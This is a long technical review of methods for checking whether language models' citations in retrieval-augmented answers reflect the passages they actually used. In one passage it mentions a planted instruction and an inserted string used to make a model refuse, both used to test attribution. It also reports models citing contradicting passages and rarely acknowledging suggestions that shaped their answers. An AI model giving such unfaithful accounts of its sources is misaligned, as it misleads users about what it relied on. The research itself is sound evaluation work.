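*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found the same pattern in earlier models. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a House committee in 1975, one year too early. It answered 1965 when a document gave that year, but went back to 1975 when the document gave 1899.

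The model writes its original answer before anyone edits the passages, so the share of original answers that came from memory can't depend on which false year the researchers choose later. But the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B more than triples between the smallest and largest changes to the year, which is a serious problem for the claim that the test measures where answers come from.

Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and that rejecting an impossible date is good judgement. They think the smallest change, of two to five years, comes closest to measuring whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. The 4.6% and 8.5% are therefore better estimates for these two models than the default figures, but the other four models have no such estimate. A model that knows the date well can still notice a change this small.

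### The original date was still in the titles

In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited only the body of each passage. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then have 2029 in its body but still have the true year in its title. A model that copied 2016 from the title was using the passage, but the method counted its answer as coming from memory.

They discovered this when people checked the labels without seeing them first. The checkers disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and in 15 of those cases the cause was a title. Between 31% and 95% of the claims originally attributed to memory still had the true value visible in a title or in the question. Editing the titles and excluding values that appear in the question had a large effect:

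| Model | Questions | Uncorrected rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |

Most of the similarity in the uncorrected rates across datasets came from the titles, though the researchers at first took it for a stable finding. Any study that replaces facts could make the same mistake if it leaves the original value somewhere in the input.

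In an appendix, Abbas and colleagues compare their corrected range of 1.2% to 15.7% with the 12% to 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported from planting words. They attribute the gap partly to differences between the two tests, but they consider the most important reason to be that the titles made their own uncorrected rates too high.

But the titles can't explain the gap. Wallat and colleagues added words and replaced nothing, so a leftover value in a title could not have inflated their figures. The error explains why Abbas and colleagues' early results resembled those of the earlier study. The resemblance was mostly accidental, and it disappeared when the error was corrected. The two ranges don't need to agree, because neither is an estimate of the other.

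### Answers that objected to the source

Qwen2.5-14B often gave the answer in the passages but added that it might be wrong, which the researchers had not planned for. For example, when the passages said that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, the model gave that year and cited two passages, then wrote that the dates seemed unusually high and that "this could be an error in the provided information."

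The researchers counted an answer as an objection if it contained both the true and the false value and questioned the source. The 14B model produced 140 objections, about a quarter of its answers with an editable number. Llama-3.1-8B produced five, Qwen2.5-7B one and the smaller models none. The researchers wrote their list of phrases for detecting objections after reading the 14B model's answers, so they may have missed objections that other models phrased differently. But the difference is probably real, because 58% of the 14B model's undecided answers contained both values, compared with 16% of the 7B model's.

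Impossible dates aren't the main cause of the objections either. The altered dates went no later than 2029, and only 20% of the objections involved that year. When the dates were changed by two to five years, which produced no impossible dates, the model still objected 43 times.

These answers are hard to classify because the model used both sources. Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages, since each answer gives the false value. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Counting them as memory would raise it to 47%, a figure calculated from the same counts. For this model, the choice of category changes the rate more than sampling error does.

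Human checks of the corrected labels had the same difficulty. Three graduate students each judged 120 answers from the 14B model, half labelled as coming from memory and half from the passage. They saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but not the label or which value was in dispute. Their majority verdict matched 82.8% of the 116 labels that could be compared. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the students chose memory when the label was passage, and in 15 of those the answer had followed the passage while objecting to it.

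Pairs of students agreed with each other no more often, at 75% to 81%. For this model, the labels are therefore about as reliable as a careful human judgement. Nobody checked the corrected labels for the other five models.

### Why the entailment checker failed

In a comparison of ten methods, Abbas and colleagues tested whether an entailment checker could find claims from memory, which would work if their citations had less support. For each claim, they took the highest score that DeBERTa, a small checking model, gave to any of the passages. The AUROC for separating memory claims from passage claims ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models, and none of the results differed reliably from chance. Three other checkers did no better overall. When they checked only the cited passages for Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.53.

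Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. The checker then finds that the passage supports the claim, even though the claim didn't come from it.

This can't have happened in the experiment, because the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage, so no passage agreed with it. The checker also read the edited text, since the paper says that the contradiction is in the text the checker reads, and its appendix describes the checker comparing claims from memory with passages that assert something else. In the *Smokey and the Bandit* example, the claim said 1977 and the passages said 1952.

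For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory claims cited a passage containing the stated value, compared with 96.5% of the cited passage claims. Searching the cited passage for the number would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98. DeBERTa instead gave the memory claims a higher average support score, 0.33 against 0.21 for the passage claims.

Both averages are low, so DeBERTa also failed to recognize much of the genuine support, possibly because the sentences contain several facts and a checker should reject a sentence if any of them lacks support. DeBERTa can do well on easier material. Xie and colleagues found a larger version 99% accurate on 200 examples they checked, but ChatGPT had written those passages to support a given answer.

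Such checkers are known to miss changed details. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five of them on 11 datasets. When an unsupported claim shared most of its wording with the source, the checkers caught it only about half the time in summaries and long answers. *AttributionBench* (2024) also lists insensitivity to fine detail among the main causes of error. *EQUATE* (2019) had already found the same problem with numbers. When researchers changed a number in each of a set of claims that a news text supported, the accuracy of an early GPT model fell from 72% to 51%.

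A checker can compare the values one by one instead. *SEVA* (2026) gives the example of a claim that mentions 500 participants from 12 countries, when the source mentions 500 volunteers from 8 nations. Its checker matches the 500, finds that 12 and 8 differ, and rejects the claim. A checker that did this reliably would have caught the claims that came from memory rather than from the edited passages.

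It would not help when a claim from memory has a correct citation, which even a perfect checker should accept. In that case, Abbas and colleagues' argument holds by definition. To test it, they could have scored the original answers against the unedited passages and used the edited run only to label the claims. The result would probably also have been close to chance, but this time for the reason they give.

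The citation figures need the same care, because a model that repeats 1977 and cites a passage that says 1952 has made an incorrect citation, not a correct but unfaithful one. The experiment shows that models readily cite passages that contradict their answers. They would presumably cite just as readily when the passage agrees, which is the usual case, but the experiment excludes that case by editing the passage so that each answer can be labelled as coming from the passage or from memory.

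### When memory and passage agree

In real use, a passage can conflict with the model's memory, for example when a fact has changed since training. The experiment is directly relevant to those cases, where a model may repeat the old value and cite a page that gives the new one. In most retrieval, however, the passages and the model's memory agree, and a model's behavior in a conflict may not reliably predict its behavior when there is none.

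A model that repeats the original year may have ignored the passages, or it may have read them, detected the conflict and answered from memory. The objections from Qwen2.5-14B show that a model can detect such a conflict, and a model could also do so without mentioning it in the output. Before the edit, when the passage didn't conflict with its memory, the model might have taken the year from the passage.

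Following the false year is just as ambiguous. When Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages, it could produce the original value for 220 claims. For 191 of these (87%), it still followed the edited passages, which shows that it can use a passage even when it has memorized a different answer. But with the original passages, either the passage or memory would have been enough for those 191 claims, and the edit can't show which one the model used.

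For another 205 claims, the model could not produce the value without the passages, yet it repeated the original value for about six of them after the edit. The passages may have helped it recall the value, or it may have worked out the year from other facts in them. Either way, the method attributes these answers entirely to memory, even though the passages helped.

Removing information instead of replacing it avoids the conflict. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this mainly with suggestions from users. They call a suggestion influential if the model adopts the suggested answer but gives it in at most one of four attempts without the suggestion. If the model gives that answer in at least three of the four attempts anyway, the suggestion is non-influential. When asked what they had relied on, nine of 11 frontier models acknowledged an influential suggestion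 in only 1% to 31% of cases.

They also trained models on labels from the removal test. Among answers that agreed with the user's suggestion, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at reporting whether the suggestion had changed its answer rose from 49%, about chance, to 77%. A model's report can therefore give the user some information about whether the answer depended on the suggestion, even when the agreement itself gives none. But Zhou and colleagues caution that "non-influential" means only that the answer did not change when the suggestion was removed. The model may still have relied on the suggestion internally.

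The two kinds of test can therefore give opposite results for the same claim. Suppose a model learned in training that the iPhone came out in 2007, and the passage it is given includes the same date. If an experimenter changes the date in the passage to 2009, the model will probably write 2009, so by that test the answer came from the passage. If the experimenter removes the passage instead, the model will still write 2007, so by that test the answer came from memory.

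## Which passages mattered: tests that remove part of the context

Removing text works for any kind of claim, unlike replacing a fact. Removing the passages one at a time gives each passage its own score.

### One passage at a time

The simplest method is the leave-one-out test. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the formula. Let *Q* be the question, *C* the full set of passages, *R* the model's response and *sᵢ* one passage:

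score of *sᵢ* = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *sᵢ*)

The model computes how likely it would have been to write the same response if the passage had been missing. It doesn't write a new one. If removing a passage lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage scores about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2. A score of zero means removing the passage made no difference, and a negative score means it made the response more likely.

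Scoring *n* passages takes *n* + 1 runs of the model. That is manageable for five passages but takes a lot of computation for every sentence of a long document. Liu and colleagues reuse the computation for the text before the removed part, which saves about half the work. They also remove whole paragraphs first and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. They use a small model in place of a large one from the same family, because the two give similar scores. Together, these shortcuts can make the test more than 300 times faster.

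Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove a stronger result about the computation required. If the response's probability changes smoothly enough as parts of the prompt are gradually removed, the number of model evaluations depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt. They checked the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Scores computed with fewer evaluations still measure the same thing, however, so any flaw in the leave-one-out test remains.

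### Many random removals

The leave-one-out test never removes two passages together. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, does so in three steps:

1. Make many versions of the input, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each version, compute the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the sentences each version contains.

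The fitted model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + … + *w_d v_d*

where *vᵢ* is 1 if a version contains sentence *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *wᵢ* is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Tracing a response this way costs about 32 times as much as writing it, but the same 32 runs serve for every statement in the response.

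Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models and three datasets. They measured how far the response's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 versions, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, including the leave-one-out test, attention weights and similarity of meaning.

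Both checks use removal to judge a method based on removal. Trinh and colleagues object that such checks can't show whether removal is the right measure. Planted instructions give more independent evidence, because the experimenter knows what caused the response. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid an instruction in an article and the model obeyed it, ContextCite gave the instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

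One apparent miss may have been correct. The researchers had inserted a string of characters to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, a town in New York. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the inserted string. But the model refused to discuss this subject even without the string.

A planted instruction is easy to trace, though, because it appears only once and the model can't have memorized it. In ordinary text, removing one sentence can change the meaning of another. If a passage reads "Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the first sentence can make "he" refer to someone else. The test can also miss a source because of what the model has already written. If the model has just written that a man was born in 1990, it can add that he is 34 without any passage,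 so the test may find no source for his age.

### Removal as a reward for good citations

ContextCite works on a finished response and ignores any citations in it. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal to improve the citations themselves. Let *r* be a statement and *E* the sentences it cites. They combine two scores:

necessity = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

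sufficiency = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

Necessity is high if the statement becomes unlikely once the cited sentences are gone. Sufficiency is high if the statement stays likely when the model has only those sentences. Adding the two cancels the term they share:

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The model computes this reward from its own probabilities, so nobody has to label the citations. Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a model that other researchers had already trained to cite individual sentences. They first had it propose ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest reward. Then they trained the model to prefer such sets to its original ones. These are the average results on five long-document tasks:

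| Version | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Best of ten proposals | 77.5 |
| Trained on the reward | 77.9 |
| Trained, then best of ten | 79.1 |

Both parts of the reward helped. On HotpotQA, choosing by necessity alone raised citation F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, and choosing by sufficiency alone raised it to 67.0. Using both gave 68.8.

Another weakness of the reward is that citing more text can raise it. Without a correction, the trained model's average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens and its HotpotQA score fell to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues therefore added random nearby citations to the rejected examples until they were about as long as the preferred ones, and the score rose to 71.5. The correction worked with 2,000 training examples but not with 8,000, when citations grew to 195 tokens and the score fell to 64.4.

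GPT-4o awarded these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement, which is a test of citation correctness. Chuang and colleagues had trained the model to cite the sentences it used. Those sentences often do support the statement, but the model could have gained the same five points just by getting better at finding supporting sentences, so the scores don't show that its citations became more faithful.

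When a model already knows a fact, the statement is likely with or without the cited sentences, so the reward is close to zero whichever sentences the model cites.

### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose someone asks when the invented Orrin Bridge opened, which the model can't know from training. Passages 1 and 2 both give the year as 1931, and the other three passages don't mention it. The model answers "1931". These are its (equally invented) probabilities of giving that answer:

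| Passages in the input | Probability of "1931" |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.95 |
| All except passage 1 | 0.95 |
| All except passage 2 | 0.95 |
| All except passages 1 and 2 | 0.02 |

Both passages get a leave-one-out score of zero, the same as a passage about a different bridge. Yet the year must have come from one or both of them, because removing them both lowers the log-probability by almost 3.9.

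ContextCite does better here, because about a quarter of its random versions of the context leave out both passages. A linear model fitted to the four cases in the table gives the two passages equal, positive weights. This identifies the right passages, but the model wrongly predicts that removing one would do half as much damage as removing both, when removing only one would do none. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to break down when many sources repeat the same information, and they suggest checking its predictions against removals it wasn't fitted to.

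SelfCite's reward has a different problem in this case. The reward is 3.9 for citing both passages but zero for citing passage 1 alone, because the model could have answered just as well from passage 2. A reader may be glad to have both, but a model that took the year only from passage 1 would get no reward for citing only the passage it used.

The example also shows why "the passage that caused the claim" can be ambiguous. Neither passage caused the answer if a cause is something without which the answer would have been different, but both did if a cause is something that would have been enough to produce it. The phrase could also mean the passage the model drew on as it wrote "1931", which no combination of removals can identify. The causal condition in Wallat and colleagues' definition doesn't specify which meaning applies, so a citation to passage 1 could count as faithful or unfaithful.

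One way to share the credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It adds the passages in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes when added. In the bridge example, whichever of the two passages is added first gets all the credit, so each averages half. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the rule to retrieved documents but notes that the computation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

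*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by having a language model rate how well each source supports each point of the answer. When sources overlap, the more relevant one gets more credit. This may be a sensible way to pay publishers, but it assigns credit for support and doesn't measure which sources the model used.

The model's memory can act as another copy of a fact. If the bridge were real and the model had memorized its opening date, removing both passages might change nothing either. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models on some of the relevant text and comparing how four attribution methods ranked the same context before and after training. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The training may have changed the model in other ways too, so memory may not explain the whole difference. The researchers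 also tried and failed to adapt the methods to detect whether a model had already learned a passage's content.

### How often documents repeat themselves

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long reports, papers and financial filings repeat facts. One report gives the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections, 92%, in four places: a chart and the text on page 7, and a chart and a sentence on page 34. In 19.5% of the test questions from one benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location the benchmark marks as correct. Claude labelled the copies, and a check by two people suggested that it missed some and that the true share is closer to a third.

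Repetition is probably more common in RAG, because a search looks for passages that all match the same question. In a second benchmark, which gives the model 15 retrieved candidates, 52% of the questions needed a fact that more than one candidate supported.

Yuan and colleagues then selected facts with known copies, gave models six pages that included them, and covered the relevant text with grey boxes. The last two columns show how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

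| Model | Correct answers before masking | Marked location hidden | Every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct in the first test but not in the second. Someone who ran only a test that hides one location would wrongly conclude that these answers didn't depend on the document. The samples are small and the researchers chose cases with copies, so the percentages show how badly the test can fail when facts repeat, but not how often it fails overall. Some answers stayed correct even in the second test because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

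EVICT is a method that withholds an answer if hiding the region the answer cites makes no difference. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the marked location, EVICT would withhold 86% of the model's correct answers to these questions.

ContextCite gave much the same result as in the bridge example. When a fact had copies, the marked block scored about a third of what it would have scored without them, while all the copies together scored about as much as a single unrepeated block.

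A partial remedy is to find the copies of a fact and hide them all. An automatic version of this closed 78% of the gap between hiding the marked location and hiding every known copy. This method shows whether an answer depends on a fact in the document, but Yuan and colleagues stress that it can't show which copy the model read.

### Cited documents and influential documents

Several auditing tools compare a removal score with the citations in the answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, give each retrieved document one of four verdicts, depending on whether the answer cites it and whether removing it has enough effect. Their software didn't provide probabilities, so they had the model write a new answer without the document and measured how much the output changed:

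influence = 0.8 × (difference in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (difference in the citations)

Both differences range from 0, for no change, to 1, for nothing in common.

The system was tested on 7,405 HotpotQA questions using Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. Its citation fidelity was 71.55%, and 53.53% of its answers were correct. Fidelity here is the F1 score comparing the titles of the cited documents with those HotpotQA lists as evidence. The model often cited the right documents but gave an answer that didn't match the reference, which is consistent with the gaps between answers and citations in other benchmarks. However, the answer check was a simple text comparison, so it may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

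Neither figure measures influence. Faizan and Alharthi switched removal off for the full run, because testing ten documents would have taken about 11 runs of the model for each question. Their evidence about influence comes from a single question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents. These are the verdicts on the ten documents it received:

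| Verdict | Cited? | Influential? | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Hallucinated citation | Yes | No | 1 |
| Uncited but influential | No | Yes | 7 |
| Low influence | No | No | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi conclude that a perfect set of citations can hide the influence of many uncited sources, but their definition of "influential" weakens that conclusion. They count a document as influential if its score is at least the median for that question and exceeds a small minimum. About half of the documents will therefore usually qualify, whatever their scores are, and ties at the median can raise the number.

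Some scores must have been tied, since eight of ten documents reached the median. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest can't have been below about 0.65. The "hallucinated citation" is therefore a document whose removal changed the output a great deal, only slightly less than removing the others did.

An average that high also means that the new answers shared almost no words with the original. The seven uncited documents probably did not supply that much of a correct answer about two directors' nationality. The score may instead reflect changes in wording, since a change from "Yes" to "Both were American" would count as a completely different answer. When removing almost any document has nearly the same effect, the score is little help in judging what each one contributed.

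Redundant passages can also make ProvenAI's verdicts wrong. If an answer cites one of two passages that state the same fact, removing the cited one may not change the answer, and ProvenAI would then label a valid citation hallucinated.

### Ten methods and one set of labels

Abbas and colleagues compared removal with other methods on a much larger set of claims. They used the labels from their substitution test to check how well ten scores distinguished claims that followed the passages from those that came from memory. They mostly rebuilt the methods instead of running the published versions.

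| What the score measures | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed number, with and without the passages (two methods) | 0.79 |
| Change over the whole sentence, with and without the passages (two methods) | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages (leave-one-out, necessity and sufficiency; four methods) | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Entailment, or a preference between memory and passages (two methods) | 0.51 and 0.46 |

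ContextCite was run in its published form only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507, no better than chance. The leave-one-out test scored only slightly higher on the same model, at 0.541.

Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from averaging. A sentence contains about a dozen tokens, and the disputed year may be only one of them, so a change at that token has less effect on the whole sentence's score.

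Abbas and colleagues say that removing a passage gives weak results because it withdraws support for every possible answer at once, whereas their edit makes the model choose between two values. If other passages or the model's memory still supply the value, removing a passage lowers the claim's probability only slightly, even if the claim came from that passage. Removal measures how much a passage adds to a claim's probability, which may not show where the claim came from.

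### Knowing a fact and using a source

The best score combines two measurements, one with the passages in the input and one without. Almost all of the useful information comes from the measurement without them. One version of the score uses entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one next token and high when it is unsure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the change in entropy between the two measurements, taken at the disputed number, had an AUROC of 0.776. Entropy without the passages did just as well alone, at 0.778, while entropy with them was no better than chance (0.501).

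So the score mainly detects whether the model was already confident in the number before it was given the passages. This is related to the claim's origin, because a model can answer from memory only if the number is stored there. Without passages, the models produced the value for 33% to 84% of the claims labelled as memory, compared with 10% to 60% of the others. But most of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without passages still followed the edited passages when it was given them. For claims it could answer unaided, the detector has to tell whether the model used its memory or the passages, and its AUROC was only 0.651. For claims the model couldn't answer unaided, the AUROC was 0.812.

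The labels may favour this kind of score, because a model with high confidence in a date is more likely to keep it after the edit, even if it took its original answer from the passage. For the same reason, the removal methods' low scores don't show that these methods are bad at the task they were built for, which is finding the passages that made an answer more likely.

### When a warning is worth giving

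A developer might still use the best detector to warn readers about claims that probably came from memory. Whether this helps depends on the precision of the warnings, the share that are right. Let *P* be the precision, *b* the share of claims that get a warning, and *c* the cost of missing a memory claim, relative to a cost of 1 for a false warning. Each correct warning saves *c* and each false one costs 1:

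expected gain = *b* × [*P* × *c* − (1 − *P*)] = *b* × [*P* × (1 + *c*) − 1]

The gain is positive only if *P* is greater than 1 / (1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the warnings must be right. If missing a memory claim is three times as bad as a false warning, more than a quarter must be right.

It is hard for even a fairly good detector to reach these levels when few claims come from memory. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims came from memory, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, and a detector catches half of them but wrongly flags 15% of the other 918. It would give 41 correct warnings and about 138 false ones, a precision of 23%. The warnings would be worthwhile only if missing a memory claim were at least 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

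In the actual test, none of the six models had a precision above 0.45, so if a false warning does as much harm as a correct one does good, warnings did more harm than good for every model. Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.45 on an unusually favourable set of claims, in which leaving out the model's objections had raised the share of claims that came from memory to one in five.

Weighting missed claims and false warnings equally may be too strict a standard, because a missed claim leaves the reader with a false account of where the answer came from, while a false warning only leads the reader to check a sound citation. If a missed claim counts three times as much as a false warning, warnings would reduce the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but they still wouldn't help for the other three models. The largest reduction, 46%, was also for Qwen2.5-14B,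 but it required counting a missed claim five times as much as a false warning and putting warnings on 35% of all claims.

A deployed system would do worse, because these tests gave the detector the number to check. When Abbas and colleagues had it check every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and use the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. Each answer contained about four candidate numbers, and the detector ranked the right one first only half the time.

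## What happens inside the model when it cites

Planting words, replacing facts and removing passages all change the text a model receives. With an open model, a researcher can also change the calculation between input and output and see which parts affect the citation.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 layers, each with attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP then works on each token separately, and many researchers regard the MLPs as the main store of what a model has memorized. The numbers these components produce for a particular input are called activations.

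Activation patching tests which components matter for a given behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Check how far the model's preference has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
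4. Repeat this for the other components.

If patching a component changes the answer, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching can't find components that do the same thing in both runs, such as any that encode that the answer should be a place. The results therefore depend on how the two prompts differ.

The direction of the copying matters too. Suppose a model cites a document in one run but not in another. Copying a component's activations from the citing run into the other tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the citation, while copying them the other way tests whether it is necessary. If a citation needs two components at once, restoring only one won't bring it back, but disrupting either one will remove it.

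### The choice between a bracket and a full stop

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss used this technique on Llama-3.1-8B. They ran short factual questions from the PopQA dataset twice each, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." An irrelevant one might be "Lima is the capital of Peru" (an invented example). They prompted the model to cite a relevant document as [1], and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

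After writing "Kampala", the model can either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss took the difference *D* between the scores that the model gives these two tokens. They expressed the effect of a patch as

score = (*D* with the patch − *D* with the irrelevant document) / (*D* with the relevant document − *D* with the irrelevant document)

If *D* is 3 with the relevant document and −3 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises the −3 to −1.5 scores 0.25, meaning it restores a quarter of the preference for citing.

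The path Van Dort and Heuss trace begins when the MLP in the earliest layer acts on the name "Uganda" in the document. The result then passes to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activations at that one word in the question between the two runs was enough to restore or break the citation. Since the question is identical in both runs, those activations must carry information about the document. They interpret this information as a flag that the same name appears there.

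Between layers 10 and 20, many heads and MLPs each contribute a little to the citing behaviour. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of it, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. One would expect this pattern if several conditions must hold before the model cites. Later components, including a head in layer 24, then make the bracket more likely than the full stop. Because the score compares only these two tokens, it can't show whether these later components promote the citation or suppress the full stop.

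### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss next scaled the output of the components they had found. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, increasing the output by 20% restored more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. When it had cited an irrelevant document, cutting the output to 60% of normal removed 9 of 13 spurious citations but slightly reduced factual accuracy.

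The components clearly influence citing, but strengthening them did not make the model much better at judging when to cite. Across the full set of PopQA questions, strengthening them increased correct citations and, slightly, spurious ones. The model also had only one document, so anything that made it more likely to write a citation would produce the right citation number. The experiment explains how the model decides whether to cite, but not how it chooses between passages.

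HotpotQA, which supplies several documents per question, is a harder test. Without any intervention, the model cited exactly the required documents for 0.1% of the 6,808 questions. Strengthening the same components by 20% raised this to 2.4%. Strengthening them by 30% raised the number of questions with both a correct answer and exactly the right citations from 4 to 124, which is under 2% of the total. The strict count misses some answers that name their source in words, such as "from Document 1".

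### Does citing run beside answering?

Van Dort and Heuss reasoned that if a citation depends on having used the document, the model's internal representation of the answer should strongly affect the citation. Patching showed that the answer token was not among the tokens with the most influence. They infer that the citation can come from a separate process that runs in parallel with answering and relies on shortcuts such as matching names.

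This reading is plausible, but the experiment allows others. If the model wrote "Kampala" in both runs, swapping the activations at that token would leave the answer unchanged, so the experiment could miss a citing process that checks the answer against the document. The relevant document also contained both the matching name and the answer, and a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would separate the two. Finally, the activations at "Uganda" in the question could carry both the fact about Kampala and a signal that the name is repeated, in which case the model would use the same site for answering and citing.

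The paper also describes the late decision as gathering at the final answer token, which can be reconciled with the claim that this token isn't decisive. A model predicts each new token from the position of the last one, so when a citation directly follows the answer, the signal to cite has to reach the answer's last token, whatever that signal is based on. Its presence there is therefore weak evidence of whether the content of the answer mattered.

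In one intervention on HotpotQA, however, strengthening the citing components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. If those components only affected citation, the answers should not have improved. Some may also contribute to answering, or the change may have led the model to write longer answers that more often contained the expected words.

Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge two larger gaps. They located sites but not the links between them. Finding those links would take path patching, a version of the technique that lets each change affect only one later component. They also didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't check whether these overlap with the citation sites. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) maps those components for answers that a model can copy from a text. It identifies different components for answering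 from the context and from memory, and shows that changing a small number of them switches a model between the two. A better test would combine the two approaches by making the model answer from memory with the document still in its input, then checking whether it cites the document anyway.

Results for short questions and one document may not carry over to longer work either. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied the same model and a 3-billion-parameter relative as the models wrote reports from up to 15 documents. They compared measurements for supported and unsupported citations at the citation digit, where the model selects a source. In both models, the MLPs made larger changes at supported citations. The researchers interpret this as memory confirming what the model has read.

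The result fits post-rationalisation about equally well, because a model that answers correctly from memory will often find a passage that agrees. Dassen and colleagues reply that a correct citation also requires a close match with the passages the model attends to. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, that match was stronger, weaker or no different for supported citations, depending on which of three classifiers they had selected the measurements for. Their best detector for this model had an AUROC of 0.737, and two-thirds of the citations it flagged were sound.

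### Following an answer back to its passages

Other researchers ignore the citation and use internal signals to trace the answer itself. MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, does this in two steps:

1. For each token of a finished answer, compare the model's predictions with and without the documents. Keep the tokens where they differ most, by default those more than one standard deviation above the answer's average.
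2. For each of these tokens, calculate how sensitive the model's preference for it, over the token it would have written without documents, is to each word of the documents. The most influential words show which documents to cite.

The second step uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in an input would change the output, so it doesn't require removing the documents one at a time.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83% of the time without tuning, about as often as an entailment checker run on English translations (84%). The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so this agreement doesn't confirm that the document caused the answer.

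Qi and colleagues also compared MIRAGE with the models' own citations. They had two 7-billion-parameter models answer questions that call for long explanations, deleted the citations and let MIRAGE supply new ones. An entailment checker scored both sets:

| Model | Citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Written by the model | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | Traced by MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
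| LLaMA 2 | Written by the model | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | Traced by MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

The clearest gain is in recall, because more than half of the sentences had no usable citation from the model and MIRAGE could supply one for many of them. For LLaMA 2, however, MIRAGE also produced more unsupported citations. The scores measure how well the model's citations and MIRAGE's are each supported, not how often the two name the same passage.

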